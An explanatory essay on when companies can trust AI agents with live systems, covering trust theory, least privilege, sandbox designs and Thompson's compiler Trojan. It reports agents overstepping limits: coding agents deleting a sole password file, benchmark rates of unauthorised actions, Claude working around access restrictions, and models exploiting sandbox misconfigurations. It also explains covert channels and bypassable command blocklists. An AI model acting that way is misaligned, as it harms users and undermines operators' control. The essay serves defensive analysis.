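# Trust in AI agents: whether it depends on sandboxing and security guarantees, and why people tend to trust people

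## What it means to trust an agent with a live system

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands or calling other services. A chatbot, by contrast, gives an answer and leaves the person to act on it. Research on trust in agents is about when people let an agent act for them, and when they should. It draws on computer security, where engineers study how to limit what a program can do, and on psychology and management, where researchers have studied trust between people for much longer.

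Suppose a company has to merge duplicate records in its customer database, move the addresses into a new table and delete the leftovers. The database is a production system, a live system that real customers depend on, as opposed to a test copy. The work has to happen at two in the morning, when few customers are shopping. The company can give the job to one of its engineers or to an AI agent. Nobody will be watching in either case, so the agent would run unattended, with no person to approve its actions. Some agents show a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it, but the prompt is useless unless somebody is awake to answer.

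One way the company can reduce its risk on the night is to rehearse the job on a copy of the data in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact. Sandboxes are not perfect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes an escape, in which a model exploits a flaw in the boundary, from a misconfiguration, in which people have set the boundary up wrongly. In the recent internal evaluations it ran inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no escapes but several misconfigurations that models had made use of. Even a perfect sandbox could not isolate the agent from the live database for the whole job, because the job is to change that database.

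Under the rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Here that might mean an account that can edit customer records but cannot access payments or backups. The damage limit is the most harm the agent, or the engineer, could still do with the access granted, after recovery from backups or by other means. If the last backup dates from midnight and the agent cannot reach it, the most data the company can lose is about two hours of customer activity, though restoring the rest will take time. If the agent's password also opens the backup store, the company could lose the whole database. If the agent can send data out of the company, it could leak customers' details, which no backup can undo.

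### Trust and reliance

Reliance is behaviour. The company relies on the agent if it hands over the job and nobody stays to supervise. Trust is a state of mind in the people who make that decision, and the two definitions researchers cite most often describe it differently.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, based on an expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting. This willingness holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The paper is about people in organisations, and it restricts the definition to parties that seem to act by their own will. In its example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. People disagree about whether an AI agent is enough like a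 colleague to count, partly because some philosophers hold that only a party capable of betrayal can be trusted.

The engineering researchers Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, avoided that difficulty with a definition that covers both machines and people. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something. (Their "agent" can be a person or any automated system.) They place this attitude in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, but other things can intervene along the way. A manager may trust the agent and still not use it because setting it up would take longer than the job, while another may use it without much trust because the only engineer is ill.

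*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) showed that the two definitions fit together. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, essentially how trustworthy the other party seems. Mayer and colleagues define it as an intention, which a person forms by weighing that attitude against the perceived risk of the situation. Drivers often say they trust their navigation system but stay on their usual road at rush hour, which means they have the attitude without the intention.

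In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person takes a risk once trust exceeds the perceived risk, so a company might give an agent access to a live system either because it has come to trust the agent more or because it has limited the damage the agent can do. Locking down the agent's account does only the second. If the controls were tight enough, Mayer and colleagues would not call the result trust, because people can cooperate without trust when they have little to lose. They add that strong controls may keep trust from growing, since observers attribute good behaviour to the controls. If an agent works for a hundred nights without incident in an account that cannot delete anything, the company learns little about what the agent would do with permission to delete.

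### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier work on why one party seems trustworthy to another, and reduced the reasons to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the other party wants to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. The model also includes each person's general propensity to trust, which matters most before they have any information about the other party.

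Lee and See proposed three parallel grounds for trusting a machine, drawn from earlier research on automation: performance, process and purpose. For the overnight job, the two models correspond roughly as follows.

| Mayer and colleagues, on people | Lee and See, on automation | What the company would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | Has it merged records like these correctly before? |
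| Integrity | Process: how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Does it keep to the tables in its instructions, and stop when it finds something unexpected? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended | Did the developer build it for unattended work on live data? |

The match in the bottom row is only approximate, because a colleague's goodwill towards the company differs from a developer's intention for a product. The benevolence in question may be the developer's more than the agent's.

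Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and Mayer and colleagues thought that a perceived lack of any one could undermine trust. They give the case of a mentor who has great skill and a spotless reputation but no particular attachment to a junior employee, who might therefore not confess a mistake to the mentor. Predictability isn't enough either. People don't want to bring bad news to a boss who predictably punishes whoever brings it. Similarly, an agent that always deletes whatever looks unused would be easy to predict but a poor choice for the database. Lee and See add that trust with several grounds can be quite robust, but that it tends to be fragile when it has only one, such as a company's knowledge that an agent usually gets the right answer.

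### Skill and respect for limits

Agents can be good at a task and careless about its limits. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless requests in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two pieces of junk, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords to a production database. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products in the illustration deleted the passwords. They had done what the user asked, so they would have passed a test of ability.

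Across 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Qu and colleagues counted how often an agent took at least one action that the user had not authorised. The rate depended heavily on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, which let it proceed freely, and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Agents completed similar shares of their tasks in the two products, averaging about 70% and 75% across the three models that the researchers ran in all four products. Removing a paragraph that spelled out what the user had consented to also raised the rate, from zero to 17.1% on 76 hand-picked scenarios with another model in Claude Code. That effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios.

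These figures are probably somewhat high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario. But *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up benchmark that searches for scenarios adaptively, found overstepping on 19.51% of harmless tasks. The safer product was the one that pauses to ask, which is a problem for the overnight job because nobody would be available to answer at two in the morning.

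The behaviour also occurs outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and one kind of case in which it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

A good result in the morning would not show whether the agent had kept to its limits. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that test computer security under agreed rules, reviews every action in the agent's record as well as the result, because an agent may attack a forbidden machine, find nothing there, and leave no trace in the outcome. It describes the ideal agent as "not necessarily the most capable one", but one with enough skill for the job that also keeps to the rules. The company would likewise have to read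 the log of the night's commands as well as check that the customer records look right.

### Actual trust and justified trust

Discussions of trust in agents often confuse three questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether people trust agents, why they do, and when that trust is justified. The company's managers might trust the agent a great deal for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

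Researchers can study trust in agents through surveys, which measure attitudes, and through records of behaviour. A good survey compares the agent with the alternative. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) measures trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both for the same activity, a comparison that earlier studies rarely made. But what people say may not predict what they do. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a data-analysis task from a real hiring process. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work. A sample of 20 is too small to establish this, but the finding is reason enough to want logs of actual use alongside questionnaires.

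Any measure of trust also has to specify the task. Mayer and colleagues insisted that "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?", and the answers do change with the task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. They rated their trust between 3.80 and 3.95 out of 5 for four of the tasks, but at 3.10 for sending an email to a professor. They rated their wish that the agent would ask before acting at 4.65 for the email and no higher than 2.85 for any other task. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good, but they were bothered that the agent had sent it without a preview, a reaction the researchers named delegation regret. The students also tended to agree, at 4.00 out of 5, that they would feel comfortable with the agent only in a sandbox or another low-risk setting.

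Explaining such attitudes takes experiments that change one thing and measure whether trust changes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that reviews of the field consistently find that people trust a system more when they perceive it as accurate. The reviews also describe algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. A few visible errors can lower trust by more than the errors warrant as evidence. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that the email stood out because it was irreversible and another person would see it. A check on which file to submit for a grade did not get the same reaction, though a mistake there would have had worse consequences. Their tasks differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. If they are right, though, people would be slow to trust an agent to change a live customer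 database, whatever the agent's record.

None of this shows that the trust is deserved. In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. Eleven of the 20 submitted an analysis with a basic flaw: the agent had made up the outcome from the same data it then used to predict it, so the impressive accuracy figures were meaningless. Taking part in the agent's work doesn't necessarily correct misplaced trust either. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used agents for simulated everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. People who joined in the planning and execution could fix some of the agent's mistakes, but their trust still didn't match whether the outcome was correct. The researchers think plausible plans misled them.

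Lee and See use the word "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. People can trust a system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a malfunctioning navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. To judge calibration, researchers need evidence about the system itself, such as containment tests, incident reports and operating records, because asking people how they feel doesn't provide it.

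The evidence needed to trust an agent depends on who checks its work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling the same software fix. If a developer reads the fix before accepting it, the main concerns are whether it is correct and suits the surrounding code. If the agent installs it without review, the main concerns are how severe a failure would be, how easy it would be to notice and recover from, and whether the agent is consistent, since it will make the next such decision alone too. The researchers have not tested their conceptual framework on real deployments, but it explains why a good record as a supervised assistant does not qualify an agent to work unsupervised.

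The company also has to judge the alternative. In the model of Wisniewski and colleagues, the right decision depends on comparing the likely gains and losses with the AI system to those without it. People can judge the system accurately and still choose badly because they misjudge what would happen without it. Here the alternative is an engineer working alone at two in the morning, who also makes mistakes, so the company should consider the engineer's record as well as the agent's. It should compare the whole range of outcomes, not just the average. The agent may make fewer mistakes and still be the worse choice if its account can reach the backups and the engineer's cannot. Removing that access could reverse the decision without any change to the agent.

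## Theories of why people trust people

A company that leaves its database to an engineer at two in the morning may hardly think of it as a risk. Philosophers and sociologists have explained this kind of trust in several ways. Some point to the person's motives, and others to the employers, professions and laws around that person. The difference matters for AI agents because a company can build rules and checks around an agent but may not find in the agent the motives that make an engineer dependable. The main theories are older than AI agents, so applying them takes some interpretation.

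### Good will and betrayal

The view that we can trust only a party capable of betraying us owes much to the philosopher Annette Baier. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Trusting someone means relying on their good will, rather than on habits, fear or other motives that a hostile person might also have. If someone has poisoned food in a shop, for example, customers may keep shopping there because they expect newly hired guards to scare poisoners away, even though they no longer trust their fellow shoppers. Similarly, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits.

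Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". An AI agent may be unable to bear anyone good or ill will. Its friendly manner is poor evidence that it can, since developers train models to be helpful. If it can't, the company merely relies on the agent, much as the neighbours relied on Kant. The agent could still be a good choice. The company may merely rely on some people too, such as a contractor who works carefully for the fee.

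Baier also analysed trust as entrusting, in which one person leaves something valuable in another's care and allows some discretion about how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even with kind intentions, because nobody left that decision to the babysitter. Most people pick up cues about the limits of their discretion. In the scenario by Qu and colleagues, the coding agents that deleted the only copy of a password file also made a decision that nobody had left to them.

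Following instructions to the letter would not solve the problem. In another of Baier's examples, a stranger in a library shoves a reader out of the way of falling books. The reader would be grateful for the unrequested shove, but a stranger who grabbed the reader from behind to teach a lesson about safety could not expect gratitude. Similarly, the company would want an agent to stop work on the database if it noticed that the backups were corrupt, even if nobody had told it to check them. Researchers can test this kind of judgement by watching what an agent does, without first settling whether it has a will.

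### An interest in the relationship

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin described trust as "encapsulated interest": I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason of your own to take my interests seriously. You don't need to feel any good will toward me. An engineer who hopes to keep the job, or to leave with a good reference, has this kind of incentive. It is weaker once the engineer has resigned, so the employer has reason to cancel the engineer's passwords promptly. Critics object that self-interest cannot explain all trustworthiness, because some people behave decently even when they have nothing to gain.

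An agent seems to fail Hardin's condition. It has no evident stake in whether the company uses it again, and if it starts each job with no memory of the last, it has no relationship to preserve. The developer does have a stake, because it wants the company to keep paying. But a developer with a million customers loses little when one of them leaves. A failure that other customers hear about could hurt it more, so its interest protects a small company better against a widely known defect than against a problem that affects only that company's database.

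### Confidence in systems

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), the sociologist Niklas Luhmann separated trust from confidence. People have confidence when they expect things to go well and do not consider alternatives, as when they leave the house each morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose to take an avoidable risk and the possible harm is greater than the benefit they hope for, as when they leave a babysitter unsupervised. The probability of harm could be the same in both cases. People blame outside causes when their confidence proves mistaken, but they regret their own decision when their trust does.

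Luhmann associated trust with partners and confidence with systems such as money. His earlier book *Trust and Power* (English edition, 2017) has separate chapters on personal trust and system trust. It treats trust as a way of coping with more possible futures than anyone can plan for, since people who trust can act as though some of them will not happen.

Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust suggests a reason to hesitate over agents that is unrelated to their error rate. If a company has always given overnight work to engineers, managers rely on confidence and can blame a failure on the engineer or bad luck. A manager who gives the same job to an agent has made a visible choice, which requires trust, and may regret it more after an identical failure. Luhmann also thought that trust can turn back into confidence once people stop seeing an alternative. If agents became the usual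 way to do maintenance, managers might stop worrying about them even if they had become no safer.

Anthony Giddens, another sociologist, asked how people come to trust systems they do not understand. Most airline passengers cannot judge an aircraft's engines or its pilots' training. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Giddens called such trust in expert systems a "faceless commitment", and contrasted it with the "facework" that sustains trust between people who meet. Both kinds of trust are involved at "access points", where people deal with the system's representatives. Passengers know that their safety depends on the system as a whole, but Giddens thought the cabin crew's casual cheerfulness probably reassures them as much as any number of safety statistics.

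An agent's messages can offer the same kind of reassurance, but with less justification. A cabin crew's calm is at least weak evidence that the flight is going well, because the crew shares the passengers' danger. An agent can write a calm progress report while it is damaging the database. Plausible plans seem to have misled people in a similar way in the study by He and colleagues.

Giddens also observed that experts keep much of their work "backstage". Patients would probably trust hospital staff less if they knew about every mistake on the wards. A company can log every command an agent runs, but an engineer may leave no record of much of their work, including mistakes they quietly fix. Managers who read the logs could conclude that the agent is less reliable than the engineer, even if both make the same number of mistakes. Experiments would have to test whether people judge machines more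 harshly than they judge other people.

Giddens did not explain in detail how trust in a representative spreads to the organisation. Frens Kroeger, who researches trust between organisations, addressed this in *Trusting Organizations* (2012), arguing that customers transfer their trust if they see the representative's conduct as typical of the organisation and its routines. This is hard to judge with people, because a good salesperson improvises as well as following company rules. It is easier with agents, because copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that largely determine how the model behaves. A customer therefore has some reason to treat one copy's conduct as typical of the rest in similar conditions. An agent's failure at one company could make many other companies trust the developer less, with better justification than when one engineer's mistake damages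 the reputation of a profession.

### Past dealings, similarity and institutions

Lynne Zucker (1986), a sociologist who studied the history of the American economy, identified three sources of trust: past dealings, shared characteristics and institutions. Drawing on Zucker, Susan Shapiro's *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) describes how, in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, migration, longer-distance trade and the rapid turnover of firms undermined trust based on personal dealings. People increasingly had to do business with strangers. Kroeger objects that Zucker's approach treats favourable conditions, such as similarity within a group, as though they produced trust automatically. People still have to interpret these conditions and act on them.

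An AI agent can earn trust through past dealings, building up a record at a company as an engineer does. But that record may suddenly lose some of its value if the developer replaces the model with a new version, whereas engineers usually change gradually.

Similarity is a weaker basis for trust. It can help people predict one another, because people with a common background have often learned the same norms. But an AI agent can write like a colleague without having learned a colleague's norms, such as when to stop and phone someone.

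Institution-based trust is the kind that AI agents are most likely to gain. It rests on law, licensing, audit or insurance rather than on knowing the individual. *Trust and its Impersonal Nature*, a reference article, attributes it to guarantees, safety nets and a sense that the situation is normal. Companies could obtain guarantees for agents fairly soon, but dealing with agents would take longer to feel normal.

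### Employees are contained too

Institution-based trust raises a serious objection to comparing trust in people with trust in agents. The company has checked the engineer's references, signed a contract, restricted passwords and bought insurance, and it can call the police, all without knowing the engineer's motives. If these protections are what make people comfortable, then trusting people is largely trusting institutions, and a company could build similar institutions around an agent.

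Much of the support for the objection comes from Shapiro's article on people who hand money or authority to strangers they can neither supervise nor punish, such as a pension fund's managers. (Shapiro calls these strangers "agents", in the older sense of people who act for others.) People who do this depend on a large system of safeguards. The table lists the main safeguards with their nearest equivalents for an AI agent.

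| Safeguard on an employee | Nearest equivalent for an agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| References, qualifications, background checks | Tests before use, and the same model's record elsewhere | Tests can be more extensive, but a new version can make them out of date |
| Contract and professional code | Written instructions and the developer's training | Neither covers every situation, and the agent has agreed to nothing |
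| Passwords and need-to-know rules | An account with least privilege | Almost completely |
| Separation of duties, so that no one person can complete a sensitive task | Approval by a person or a second agent | Poorly, if both agents run on the same model |
| Rotation of staff, which breaks up conspiracies | A switch to a different model | A fresh copy of the same model changes little |
| Audits and surprise inspections | Logs of every command | Well, if somebody reads them |
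| Bonding, in which an insurer covers losses from dishonest staff | Insurance for the company or the developer | Uncertain, because many customers might claim at once |
| Dismissal, loss of licence, prosecution | Withdrawal or retraining of the model | It can prevent a repeat, but may deter nothing |

Sociologists disagree about whether safeguards produce trust or replace it. Mark Granovetter thought that trust comes mainly from personal relations and that institutional arrangements are a substitute for it. Susan Shapiro replied that arrangements are substitutes only if they remove nearly all the uncertainty, and that anything less, including familiarity between friends, is a way to encourage trust. If Granovetter was right, a company's safeguards often replace trust in its engineers, and could replace trust in agents too. If Shapiro was right, safeguards that leave some uncertainty could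 help a company trust agents, as they help it trust engineers.

The same safeguards might not be enough for an agent. Shapiro describes many opportunities for abuse that remain under ordinary safeguards, and leaves open why people so rarely take them. Contracts cannot anticipate every situation, and clients often lack the expertise to know what to forbid. The criminologist Donald Cressey, whom Shapiro quotes, told accountants that strict enough controls would greatly reduce fraud but would also allow very little business to be done. Employers accept the gaps partly because most employees don't exploit them, whether from conscience, habit or loyalty. A company that gave an agent an engineer's permissions would leave the same gaps, and would rely on the agent not to exploit them, as it had relied on the engineer.

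Tighter controls can compensate, but they involve a tradeoff that Shapiro compares to the two kinds of error in a statistical test: narrow rules block useful actions, and loose rules permit harmful ones. For example, an agent that is not allowed to delete anything cannot finish merging the customer records. The company might let it mark the duplicates and have an engineer delete them in the morning, which is safer but gives up part of the benefit of running it unattended.

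### Punishment, copies and speed

An engineer tempted to copy the customer database knows that doing so could lead to dismissal and prison. An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose. A developer can withdraw or retrain a model that misbehaves, but this is closer to repair than punishment unless the prospect of it changes what the model does. Fear of punishment does more to prevent deliberate wrongdoing than honest mistakes, such as typing the wrong table name when tired, although it may make the engineer check twice. Fear can also do harm. Shapiro notes that greater liability encourages people to protect themselves, for instance by ordering unnecessary medical tests or avoiding bad news.

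Another problem is that copies of one model can fail together without conspiring. Separation of duties works on people because two employees would have to conspire, or happen to make compatible mistakes, for damage to get through. Suppose an agent corrupts some records on one night in a hundred. If an independent checker misses one such error in ten, damage gets through on one night in a thousand. If the checker is another copy of the same model and misses nine in ten, damage gets through on nine nights in a thousand. These numbers are invented, and the true overlap in errors would depend on the model and the task, but they show why a second agent may add much less safety than a second person.

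The same problem affects insurance, which works by spreading risk. If *N* companies each have a probability *p* of a loss this year, the expected number of losses is *Np*, however closely the losses are related. The variance, which measures how far the total tends to stray from that average, is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*],

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two companies' losses. With 1,000 companies and a 1% risk for each, the insurer expects ten losses. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about three. A correlation of only 0.05 raises it to about 22, so the insurer must hold far more money in reserve to cover a bad year. In the extreme case, one defect in a shared model could bring claims from every customer in the same week.

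People's failures can also coincide. Engineers learn from the same manuals and copy the same faulty scripts, and Shapiro warns that one breach of trust can set off a chain of failures among institutions that depend on one another. Uniformity among copies of a model also has advantages. A developer can correct a defect in every copy, and a test on one copy provides evidence about the others, whereas an engineer's good record is little evidence about a colleague. A company that wants two independent opinions could use models from two developers or, more safely, an agent and a person. Models from different developers may have learned some of the same mistakes, so the company would need to test whether they miss the same errors.

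Agents also act faster than people can respond. Dismissing someone, suspending a licence or bringing a lawsuit takes days or years, and an agent can run hundreds of commands before anyone has read the first. Speed matters less than it seems in the overnight example, because nobody would be watching the engineer either, and an engineer can also destroy a table with one command. But an engineer who sees something odd after ten records may pause before changing the next ten thousand, while an agent that does not pause will already have changed them all. The company can slow the agent down by limiting how many records it may change per minute or by holding deletions for a day. These limits give people time to respond, but they only help if somebody checks before that time runs out.

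### Who checks the checkers

Safeguards depend on people and organisations that somebody has to trust. Shapiro calls auditors, inspectors, licensing bodies and insurers the "guardians of trust", and argues that they have the same opportunities for abuse as the people they oversee. Their clients are seldom expert enough to judge their work. An accounting firm may get half its revenue from one company, and could lose that business by writing a truthful but damaging report. Some swindlers invented insurance companies with official-looking logos to reassure investors. The usual response to such failures is to add another layer of oversight, which also needs overseeing.

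The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a lecture published by the University of Cambridge that trust is necessary because all guarantees are incomplete, and that even elaborate measures to prevent betrayal must eventually rest on trust. The sociologist Guido Möllering argued in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (2005) that institutions can be a basis for trust, but that people who rely on them must also trust the institutions themselves.

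Reading a piece of software's code is not enough to avoid this regress. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his Turing Award lecture. Programmers write and read source code, which a program called a compiler translates into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. Thompson hid a flaw in the binary that did not appear in the source code.

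The trick works because a program can print a complete copy of its own source code, along with any amount of extra material, and because a compiler can retain information that its source no longer contains. The compiler for the language C, for example, is itself written in C. Suppose its programmers want it to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, character code 11. They write the number 11 into the source once, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself, because the installed compiler already contains the number and passes it on to each new version.

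Thompson used these facts to build a Trojan horse, a harmful function hidden in a useful program:

1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the login program's source would find nothing wrong, but a reader of the compiler's source would soon see the change.
2. He added a second change, which recognised when the compiler was compiling a new version of itself and inserted both changes into that version.
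3. He compiled this source, installed the binary as the official compiler and deleted both changes from the source.

From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler would get another compromised compiler. Reading the source of either program would not reveal the attack. Thompson added that a similar attack could hide in other tools, or even in the microcode that controls a processor, where it would be even harder to find. In security engineering, the trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Thompson's attack shows that this includes the compiler and whatever compiled that compiler.

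"You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," Thompson concluded. Since almost nobody can create a whole computer system alone, the line under the lecture's title suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Thompson ended the lecture by discussing social controls on such people, much like Shapiro's. He said breaking into a computer should carry the same stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house, and he expected the criminal law to become stricter.

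Engineers can check more than Thompson's conclusion suggests. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a countermeasure. An engineer compiles the clean source with the suspect compiler. Separately, the engineer compiles the same source with a second compiler, then uses the result to compile the source again. If the suspect compiler is sound, the two final binaries should be identical. A difference would reveal the Trojan horse. The method requires a second compiler free of the same Trojan horse, and it shows only that the binary matches the source, so someone still has to judge whether the source is safe.

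AI agents make that last step harder. An engineer can read the ordinary software around a model, but the model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, which no programmer wrote. The closest equivalent to source code for the weights is the training data and procedure, and even with a complete and accurate copy of both, a reader could not tell what the model would do with an unusual database.

This also weakens the case for relying on trust in a system's authors. Thompson knew what he had hidden in the compiler, but a model's developer may be honest and still not know about a harmful tendency. Anthropic, for example, found that its models had taken actions on real websites that Anthropic did not intend. Besides confidence in the developer's good intentions, a company using the model therefore needs evidence that the developer can find such tendencies and reports the ones it finds.

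### Can a developer or operator answer for the agent?

An agent's developer and its operator, the company that runs it, can supply some of what the agent lacks. Both have money and reputations to lose, and courts can hold them liable. Their staff can show good will or betray someone in Baier's sense. A developer that hid a known defect from its customers would betray them, even if the agent itself could not. The developer's staff can also serve as Giddens's access points, because customers can question them and judge their answers.

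How much a customer gains from this depends on the contract. If it limits the developer's liability to a month's fees, the developer has little financial reason to prevent a loss a thousand times larger. Full liability would give the developer a stronger incentive, but it might then restrict the agent so heavily that the agent was of little use. The two parties may also disagree about what caused a failure, with the developer blaming the permissions the customer granted and the customer blaming the command the model chose. They can agree in advance who is responsible for what, though theory cannot settle who actually takes the blame.

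Insurance could help by compensating the company and by giving the insurer a reason to demand precautions. Shapiro reports that insurers may set standards, inspect operations and charge less to policyholders with good records. But people with generous cover may become careless, and compensation does little for customers whose addresses have already leaked.

Independent auditors could examine the developer's tests. Shapiro's warning about who pays the inspector applies here, because an auditor that developers choose and pay has a reason to be lenient. It would help if customers or insurers paid instead, as investors did with one of the bond-rating firms in Shapiro's article. The auditor would still need enough access and expertise to find defects the developer had missed.

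The operator's responsibility is more immediate, because the operator decides what the agent can reach. The company could name one engineer to answer for the overnight job, someone who has a career at stake, knows which tables matter and can be on call. Naming an engineer makes the work safer only if that person has the authority to refuse the job, narrow the agent's permissions and keep the backups out of its reach, as well as enough time to read the log in the morning. Otherwise, the engineer would be blamed for mistakes they had no means to prevent.

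## What a sandbox can guarantee, and what tests of it show

An engineer who sets limits on an agent that runs overnight needs to know whether the agent could get past them, and what harm it could do within them. Computer scientists studied both questions long before AI agents existed, because organisations already ran programs written by people they had no particular reason to trust.

### The confinement problem

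*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. Programmers already knew fairly well how to stop a service from reading or changing anything the customer had not shared with it. But the service could still harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

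The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the service may not call any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can carry information. A service could also hide a few bits of data in the size of its bill, or vary its load on the computer so that another program could read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called routes like the last one, which nobody intended for communication, covert channels.

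Lampson's more practical rule is that if a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that program or confine it too. At a minimum, the customer has to trust the operating system. If blocking a covert channel is impractical, the customer can limit how much information it carries. How much that helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a program would need about six months to leak 100,000 email addresses of 20 characters each, but only about two minutes to leak a 128-bit encryption key.

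The rule about calls is hard for AI agents to follow. Many companies run the agent's software on their own machines but use a model on the developer's servers, so the software has to send the model whatever the model needs to choose the next command. Customer records may therefore leave the company during normal work. The company must either trust the developer with them or run a model on its own machines. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. An agent that saves notes for later jobs breaks this rule unless the company deletes them after each job.

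Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program itself. The customer would at least have the incorrect results as evidence, whereas a leak would usually leave no sign. In the overnight job, an engineer could discover a bad merge by comparing the records with a backup, but the comparison would not reveal that someone had copied them.

Least privilege is one of eight design principles from 1975 that security engineers still use. Another is to keep protective mechanisms small and simple enough to inspect line by line, because ordinary use rarely exposes flaws that let unauthorized users in. Others are to check every access, to share as few mechanisms as possible between users, and to make the controls easy enough that people set them correctly.

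The principles also include refusing anything that nobody has explicitly allowed. People who run coding agents often do the opposite and list the commands the agent may not run. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, describes an automated test of 1,709 such lists from the code-sharing site GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A list of permitted commands would be safer, but someone must work out in advance what the agent will need.

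### What different sandboxes share with the host

Types of sandbox differ mainly in how directly an agent's system calls reach the kernel of the host, the computer on which the sandbox runs. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and other programs request access to them through system calls.

An ordinary container, such as a Docker container, gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. The host's kernel still handles the program's system calls, although filters can block some of them. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise", because one flaw in how the kernel handles a permitted call may be enough. Filters work best when engineers tailor them to a particular program, which is difficult with an agent because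 nobody knows exactly which programs it will run.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and answers system calls itself. If an agent asks for the number that identifies its process, for example, gVisor looks it up in its own table without consulting the host. Some calls still lead gVisor to make calls to the host, but only from a restricted set. The developers wrote it in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and they say that an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code.

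A virtual machine goes further by simulating a whole computer, with its own operating system, and the processor's hardware helps to enforce the boundary. The software that creates and runs virtual machines can be very large. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker: Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications*, report that one popular combination, KVM and QEMU, has over a million lines of code and needs up to 270 different system calls. Amazon developed Firecracker to replace QEMU, and the paper reports that it has 96% fewer lines of code. Firecracker runs microVMs, which are virtual machines with only a few simulated devices.

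| Type of sandbox | What answers the agent's system calls | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The whole kernel, except for calls that filters block |
| gVisor | A separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program | A restricted set of the host's system calls, and the processor |
| Firecracker microVM | A full guest kernel inside a virtual machine | The host's virtualisation software, a few simulated devices, and the processor |

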